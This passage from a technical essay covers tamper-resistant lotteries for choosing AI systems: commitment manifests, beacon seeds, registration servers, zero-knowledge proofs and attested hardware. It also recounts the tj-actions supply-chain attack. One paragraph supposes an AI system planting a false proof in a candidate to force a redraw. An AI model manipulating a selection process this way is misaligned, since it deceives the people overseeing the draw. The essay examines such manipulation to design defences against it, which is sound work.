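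Repeated draws can still do harm even if the successor is unpredictable. Each draw is another chance to get a preferred candidate, as the table of held-back bugs shows, so the rule should also limit the number of draws.

### Stopping an AI system without choosing its replacement

An AI system selected by lottery might be dangerous, so somebody has to be able to stop it quickly. But if every stop leads to a new draw, an operator who stops 22 winners has a better than even chance of getting one of three favourites. If the original seed also determines the replacements, the operator can work out exactly which winners to stop. For example, if the seed puts candidates 41, 7 and 63 first, second and third, an operator who wants candidate 63 only has to raise safety concerns about the other two.

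It is safer to make stopping a winner easy and remove the reward for doing so than to demand strong evidence first, which could leave a dangerous system running while people argue about the evidence. The operator commits in advance to a fallback, such as keeping the existing system or deploying nothing. If someone stops the winner, the operator uses the fallback, and any replacement has to come from a new round with a future seed.

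The following table is an original proposal that applies these rules to three different problems.

| | Harmless clerical error | Unsound verifier | Unsafe winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | A candidate's description gives the wrong date | A bug lets the verifier accept false proofs | The specification omits a toxin, and the winner approves orders for it |
| **Does the winner stand?** | Yes | Only if it passes a recheck with the bug fixed | No |
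| **Who may stop deployment?** | Nobody, on this ground | The operator or an independent reviewer, until the recheck is complete | The operator, the reviewer or a regulator, immediately |
| **What happens next?** | The operator corrects the record | If the winner fails, the fallback applies | The fallback applies, and the operator corrects the specification for the next round |
| **What determines any replacement?** | None needed | The seed of a new round | The seed of a new round |

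If the verifier is unsound, the important restriction is to recheck only the winner. In the software-update example, the bug fix changed the verdict on candidate 100, but candidate 90 had won and passed under both versions, so it would stay the winner. Someone who had kept the bug secret would gain nothing unless it affected the winner's proof. An AI system might also hide a false proof in one candidate as an excuse to repeat the draw, much as Levkowetz feared a chair might plant a name, but it would gain nothing unless that candidate won.

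If a sound candidate wins an even draw that included unsound ones, the result can stand, because the unsound candidates' presence doesn't favour any sound candidate over another. If 5 of 100 candidates are unsound, each of the 95 sound ones has a 1% chance of winning. Given that a sound one wins, each of the 95 is equally likely to be the winner, just as in a draw without the other five.

The recheck needs its own committed limits, because a repaired verifier might run out of time on the winner. The cautious rule would treat "unknown" as a failure here too, which gives whoever writes the repair some control over the result. Stored proof certificates reduce this problem, because checking one requires no search.

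The fallback for an unsafe winner lets an operator who prefers the existing system keep it by stopping every winner. Requiring a published reason and an independent review within a fixed time makes this harder to hide. The operator could also agree in advance that an outside body runs the next round after a second stop.

Sometimes no safe fallback exists, for instance because the existing system is failing. For such cases, the operator could commit in advance to one emergency redraw that uses a specified future beacon value and excludes the stopped candidate. With three favourites among a hundred accepted candidates, an operator who abuses this rule has a 5.9% chance of getting one of them instead of 3%. That increase may be acceptable for the sake of a quick replacement, provided that a second stop can't trigger another redraw.

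An ordinary new round reopens every choice that the first commitment fixed, including the candidate list, the specification and the weights, so whoever stopped the winner should not control these choices alone. The new round also needs its own commitment before its seed exists, and the operator must not be able to prepare several commitments and pick one later.

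## Binding the whole procedure in one public commitment

Each round of selection needs its own commitment, which has to cover about a dozen things, from the candidate files to the rule for a missing beacon value. The operator can list the hashes of all of them in one file, the manifest, and publish the manifest's hash. This is simpler than publishing each hash separately, which might leave outsiders unsure which hashes belong together. Changing any part changes the manifest's hash, so a 32-byte hash can commit the operator to terabytes of files. At the speed that Karamuk and colleagues measured on a laptop, hashing a terabyte of model weights would take about 40 minutes.

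The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a randomness beacon, and its draft guide, *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), similarly recommends that users specify in advance everything about how they will use a beacon value. In the guide's example, officials choosing polling places for an election audit write one program that turns the seed into a choice. They also write a "committing statement", which contains the program's hash, the rule for deriving the seed, the meaning of the output and the hashes of supporting files, such as a map of the precincts. The program must be deterministic, so that anyone who runs it on the same seed and files gets the same answer.

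### From frozen files to a replay

For an AI selection, the protocol has eight steps:

1. The operator stops changing the parts of the procedure and stores a copy of each, including software libraries and model weights.
2. The operator runs the verifier, records the verdicts and scores, and converts them into the numbered ticket list.
3. The operator writes the manifest, which names a future beacon round.
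4. Reviewers examine the parts and rerun the verification. If they find an error, the operator corrects it and writes a new manifest. The review closes at a published time.
5. The operator registers the final manifest's hash with several independent record-keepers, well before the named round.
6. When the beacon emits its value, the operator combines it with the manifest's hash to get the seed, and runs the committed mapping.
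7. The operator publishes the winner, the signed beacon value and every part that isn't secret.
8. Outsiders replay the draw. They recompute the hashes, check the registration time and the beacon's signature, run the mapping and compare the winner.

Corrections are harmless in step 4, because nobody knows the seed. After step 5, an error goes to the committed exception rule.

A manifest could look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

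```
format:         selection-manifest/1
draw:           dna-screening/2027/1
candidates:     sha256:5be1...  100 numbered programs
verifier:       sha256:c07a...  software, libraries, settings, limits
specification:  sha256:19d4...  clauses and thresholds
world_model:    sha256:e83f...  snapshot, with error rates
weights:        sha256:7a60...  scores and the formula for the odds
ties:           sha256:02bb...  order of equal scores, duplicates
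mapping:        sha256:d95c...  program, test seed, correct result
exceptions:     sha256:48f7...  missing beacon value, unsafe winner
verdicts:       sha256:b316...  pass, fail or unknown for each candidate
tickets:        sha256:6ec9...  the final numbered list
beacon:         drand quicknet, round 40000000, 32-byte random value
seed:           SHA-256 of manifest hash + beacon value, as raw bytes
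```

The ticket list, the mapping, the exception rule and the seed are enough to determine the winner. The other fields let outsiders check whether the ticket list was compiled honestly.

The beacon field has to name a single round because an operator who could pick the round afterwards would have many values to choose from. The drand beacon emits 28,800 values a day. Even at one value a minute, the example rate in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a beacon emits 1,440 a day. For people who fail to publish their statement in time, Kelsey and colleagues give a default of using the value from noon UTC, if possible on the first of the month, and explaining any other choice beforehand. That removes most of the freedom over the round, but it doesn't stop the operator from changing the verifier or the specification.

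The format also has to specify the order of the fields, the spacing, the line endings and the character set. Otherwise two people could type out the same manifest and get different hashes. If the fields are joined without a separator, "12" followed by "3" gives the same text as "1" followed by "23", so two different manifests could share a hash.

Even the NIST draft is inconsistent here. In one place it defines the hash $H$ over the program and the committing statement, and in another over the statement alone. An example of deriving the seed cites the beacon value of 22 February 2019 but uses the value of 4 July 2018 in the formula. An operator who adopted the draft's wording could justify at least two different seeds. Test cases with known answers, which Karamuk and colleagues publish with their specification, expose such errors before the draw.

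### Content hashes instead of version labels

If a manifest lists "verifier 4.2" instead of a hash, it commits only to a name, and the code behind that name can change. Many projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, used a tool called tj-actions/changed-files to list the files a developer had edited. A project can request such a tool by a version tag, such as v45, but anyone who controls the tool's repository can point the tag at different code. In March 2025, an attacker did this to dozens of the tool's tags at once.

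According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker made the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 point to one malicious version on 14 and 15 March. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the attacker disguised the code as the work of an automatic update program, then replaced the existing tags with new ones. The malicious code printed passwords and access keys in the projects' logs, some of which were public. Ecosyste.ms, which republishes security advisories, says more than 23,000 projects were affected.

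A project that requested an old version by its tag got the new code without changing anything itself, but it would have kept getting the old code if it had used the full hash of that code instead of the tag.

In *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA referred users of a related tool to version "3f401fe", which is the start of such a hash. Seven digits are easy to read but too few for a manifest. They have about 268 million possible values, so an operator could find a replacement file with the same seven digits by trial and error. An operator who prepared both files in advance would need only about 20,000 attempts to find two that match. The manifest therefore needs all 64 digits of each SHA-256 hash.

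In an AI selection, the operator usually controls the labels, so it can change what they refer to without attacking anyone. If the manifest says "verifier 4.2", the operator can rebuild version 4.2 with a different library after the draw. If another company hosts the AI model that judges the candidates, the operator can't hash its weights and can record only the model's name and settings in the manifest. The committed verdicts are then even more important.

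### Mixing the manifest's hash into the seed

The operator could use the beacon value directly as the seed. Kelsey and colleagues recommend hashing it together with the hash of the committing statement. If $H$ is the manifest's hash, $b$ is the beacon value and ‖ means that one follows the other, the seed is

$$r = \text{SHA-256}(H \,\|\, b)$$

Any edit to the manifest changes $H$ and gives an unrelated seed. In the software-update example, the operator could work out from the seed that installing the update would make candidate 28 win. If the seed depends on $H$, putting the updated verifier in the manifest produces a new random draw among the 99 remaining candidates, which candidate 28 has about a 1% chance of winning.

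The formula alone is weak protection. It stops the operator from choosing the outcome directly, but an operator who can still write the manifest after seeing $b$ can keep changing a comment until a favourite wins, just as they could with the unpublished name for a selection round. Only registering the manifest before the draw prevents these repeated attempts.

The formula also helps against an operator who registers several manifests in time. If the seed were the beacon value alone, the operator could put the three favourites in positions 1 to 3 of the first manifest, positions 4 to 6 of the second, and so on. Thirty-four such manifests cover all 100 positions, so one is certain to select a favourite. If each manifest's hash goes into its own seed, the 34 winners are practically independent, and the chance that at least one is a favourite falls to about 64%. That is still far too high, so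 the operator must not be able to choose among registered manifests at all.

The manifest should also include the draw's name, because an operator may run several selections from one beacon value. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can "shop" for random values by changing the order in which it takes decisions. If the hash covers the name, each selection has its own seed and the order no longer matters. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) applies the same precaution to assigning judges to cases. Each draw has an identifier made from the case number and a counter, and the participants' commitments cover that identifier, the list of participants and the ordered list of eligible judges.

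Silva and colleagues select a judge without using a beacon. Each party to the case commits to a secret number, then everyone reveals their numbers. The sum, modulo the length of the list, determines which judge is selected. The result is fair if at least one party picked its number at random. But whoever reveals last can work out the result before revealing, and may refuse to reveal.

Combining two beacons has a similar weakness. In Kelsey and colleagues' method, each beacon commits in one pulse to a value that it reveals in the next. The seed is a hash of both beacons' outputs, both revealed values and $H$, so it stays unpredictable if at least one beacon is honest. But a missing pulse cancels the attempt, so a dishonest beacon operator who sees the other beacon's value first could withhold a pulse to discard an unwelcome winner. The exception rule must cover this case too.

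### Registering one manifest per draw

NoCherry, Karamuk and colleagues' protocol for drawing audit samples from private data, also has rules for registration. An AI selection could use most of them, although NoCherry itself doesn't choose AI policies.

The data holder signs a commitment that contains the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor, and sends it to several servers run by different organisations. Every server uses the beacon value from two rounds after the anchor. Because drand emits a value every three seconds, the holder has between two and five seconds to reach all the servers. A server that receives the commitment too late must reject it and may not switch to a later round.

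Karamuk and colleagues tested this with three local servers and the live beacon. Without an anchor, a commitment that reached the servers at slightly different times could be assigned different beacon rounds. This happened in 211 trials, and in 208 of them the rounds selected different items. With the anchor, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round. An AI selection doesn't need such tight timing. If the manifest names a round a day or a week after registration, a delay of a few seconds does no harm and the public has time to save a copy of the hash.

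Each server signs a receipt with the time of registration. A dishonest server can backdate its receipt, and nobody can detect this from the receipt alone. The auditor therefore decides in advance which servers' receipts to require. If at least one of those servers is honest, the holder can't collect a full set of receipts dated before the draw once the draw has happened.

Even with early registration, the holder can register several commitments to the same data and show the auditor only the most flattering result. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the draw reveals 10% of the items. A single draw misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35. With five hidden attempts, Karamuk and colleagues calculate, the chance that at least one draw misses them all rises to 0.88. If 50 items are bad, the chance rises only from 0.0045 to 0.022. In an AI selection, each extra manifest would give the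 operator another draw, as each held-back bug did.

As a defence, NoCherry allows only one commitment per name. A name consists of the holder's signing key, a label for the series of audits and a number within that series. The auditor fixes the name beforehand, and an honest server refuses a second commitment under it. A holder who sends one commitment to some servers and another to the rest won't get a full set of receipts for either.

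Once the beacon emits its value, the holder knows which items the value selects and could still abandon the draw by discarding the receipts, blaming a server that failed to respond and starting again under a new name. So the auditor asks every required server for any commitment stored under the original name. If any server has one signed by the holder, the audit must use it, and the holder fails unless it can produce all the receipts and the selected items. The auditor accepts a new name only if every server answers and none has a commitment under the old one. A holder with a genuine network failure may therefore fail the audit without getting another try. In an AI selection, the committed fallback would apply instead.

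The operator can abandon a draw more easily if it has published only the manifest's hash, because nobody else can tell who won. If it has published the whole manifest, including the ticket list and mapping, anyone can compute the winner as soon as the beacon value appears.

Names limit the number of attempts only if names are scarce, but anyone can create a new signing key for free. Karamuk and colleagues plan a deployment in which each participating institution will have one invited identity. For AI selections, a regulator could issue one draw name for each system that an operator wants to choose. NoCherry is new, and its current version has not yet been deployed in production.

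### Parts that must stay secret

Some parts of the manifest may be unsafe to publish. The code of a DNA-screening program could help someone design a sequence that gets past it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers public agencies that use an AI model to help score grant proposals. There, applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the model instead of proposing better research. But secrecy also invites suspicion. Brazil's Supreme Court assigns cases by computer, and Silva and colleagues report that the court repeatedly refused to disclose how the system works.

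The operator can keep a part hidden with a hiding commitment, which hashes the part together with a secret random value called a salt. If each part has its own salt, the operator can later reveal one part without exposing the rest. The manifest should also leave out revealing details such as descriptive file names, since a salted hash hides only its input.

A salted hash does not guarantee that the hidden file is meaningful or that anyone can check it later. An operator could commit to a blank file, or claim to have lost the salt if the draw goes badly. Kroll and colleagues note that outsiders would know something was wrong but not what, and suggest that an oversight body could punish the operator and assume the worst about the missing file. For an AI selection, it would be better to deposit the secret parts and their salts with an independent reviewer before registration. The reviewer confirms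 that each part matches its hash and later replays the draw in private. This takes little more work than running the verification again, but the public has to trust the reviewer.

### Proving that hidden rules produced the result

Kroll and colleagues propose a way to rely less on such trust. They want an agency to be able to show procedural regularity, meaning that it made its decisions under announced rules and applied them consistently. The agency publishes separate commitments to the rules, the inputs in a particular case and the decision. It then adds a cryptographic proof that applying the committed rules to the committed inputs gives the committed decision. This is a zero-knowledge proof, so it reveals nothing else. Anyone can check the proof, and a court can still order the agency to open the commitments.

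They apply this to the US visa lottery. Well before the draw, the State Department would publish commitments to its software and to all the applications. The seed would come from a public ceremony or from outside organisations. Afterwards, a zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed software, run on the committed applications, produced the announced winners. No applicant's details would become public.

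The design applies directly to an AI selection. $A$ covers the verifier, the specification, the world model and the rules for weights, ties, mapping and exceptions. $B$ covers the candidate list and the seed, and $C$ is the winner.

Proving that a large AI model did its calculations correctly is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a system called zkLLM needs 803 seconds on one data-centre graphics card to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens of text correctly. If an AI judge of that size gave one-token verdicts on 100 candidates of that length, the proofs would take about 22 hours. That may be acceptable for an important selection, but the proofs would take far longer if the judge reasoned at length before each verdict.

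Newer systems may be much faster. One system in a comparison by Xia and colleagues proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, though they caution that the figures come from different hardware and security levels. The provers they measured first convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers or fixed-point values, so the operator has to commit the converted model and use its verdicts, which could differ from the original's on borderline candidates.

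*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method than zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check it. The faster method commits to all the model's internal values, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and reveals only those along a path through the network, which take about 12 milliseconds to check. However, its security depends on an assumption about how separable the internal values of different models are, as well as on cryptography.

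### Attested hardware

Special hardware can provide evidence about a secret computation with much less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded into this area and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Outsiders can compare the signed hashes with the ones in the manifest.

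In Bicakci's design for grant proposals, the agency signs a manifest when it adopts its policy. The manifest contains the hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and runtime software, and the agency places it in a public log that nobody can change undetected. Each evaluation then produces a signed record that links the proposal, the approved configuration and the score. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency also keeps the manifest, and would prefer a regulator or another independent body to hold it. The same reasoning applies to an operator that keeps the only register of its own draws.

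Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that binds the result of a safety test to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. They ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because their platform had no protected graphics cards. The model ran about 100 times slower than on a graphics card. By their price table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as a graphics card ($5.80 for 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12). They gave the figure as 21.7 times, which matches their price for an ordinary processor without protection. They expected suitable graphics cards to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

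Newer hardware has done better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off. Protection slowed running a model by 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. It slowed training on eight graphics cards by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field, and they measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

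Recent designs of this hardware have given up resistance to physical attacks to keep overhead low, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). An operator who wants to influence the draw may own the building where the hardware is kept, so the verification should run somewhere the operator can't reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proving that a given safety evaluation ran and gave a given result as a possible use of such hardware, but rates the technology as still needing research before regulators could rely on it.

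Attestation also doesn't show that a run was the only one. If an AI judge's verdicts vary between runs, the operator could run the attested evaluation ten times and publish the most convenient result. The manifest therefore has to fix the number of runs, and the log has to record every run that starts, including those the operator abandons.

| How outsiders check a secret part | Whom or what they have to trust | Main cost |
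|---|---|---|
| A reviewer replays it in private | The reviewer | A second run of the verification |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | 1–3% slower on recent, well-configured hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that implements it | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model |

### Bad rules, missing candidates and substituted winners

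A zero-knowledge proof can be valid even if the committed rules are wrong. If the State Department had committed its faulty 2011 lottery program, a proof would still have confirmed that the program produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues leave it to a later audit to establish whether the code follows the law. Bicakci likewise argues that attestation can prove that a grant agency applied its scoring rules, even if the rules unfairly favour certain kinds of proposal.

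A commitment to a list doesn't show where the list came from. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 acceptable candidates, and 30 of them have a defect that the operator wants in use. A uniform random draw from all 1,000 would select a defective one 3% of the time. If the operator lists only 100 candidates and includes all 30, the chance rises to 30%, and every hash and receipt is still valid. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to procedures outside their protocol, just as election auditors separately check that the set of ballots is complete.

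An operator can also add entries. Kroll and colleagues describe "shills" in the visa lottery, applications that belong to no real person. If one wins, the operator can give the visa to anybody. In an AI selection, a file that only downloads another program would serve the same purpose, so every candidate has to be self-contained.

The operator can make omissions harder by committing to the generating system, its instructions and the number of candidates before generating any. If the system's random numbers come from an earlier beacon round and its output is reproducible, reviewers can regenerate the candidates and look for missing or extra ones.

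The operator may also deploy something other than the winner. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often used updated but uncertified voting software, under pressure to include new features or bug fixes. An operator could accidentally deploy something else if the deployment script fetches the winner by a label such as "latest", the same weakness the tj-actions attacker exploited. The script should request the winner by its full hash.

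Outsiders who can't inspect the running system need further evidence. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the protected hardware loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's, and it attaches a signed statement to each answer so that a user can confirm which model produced it. A similar statement could link each answer or action to the winner's hash in the published result, which would reveal a substitution even if the operator swapped models months after the draw.
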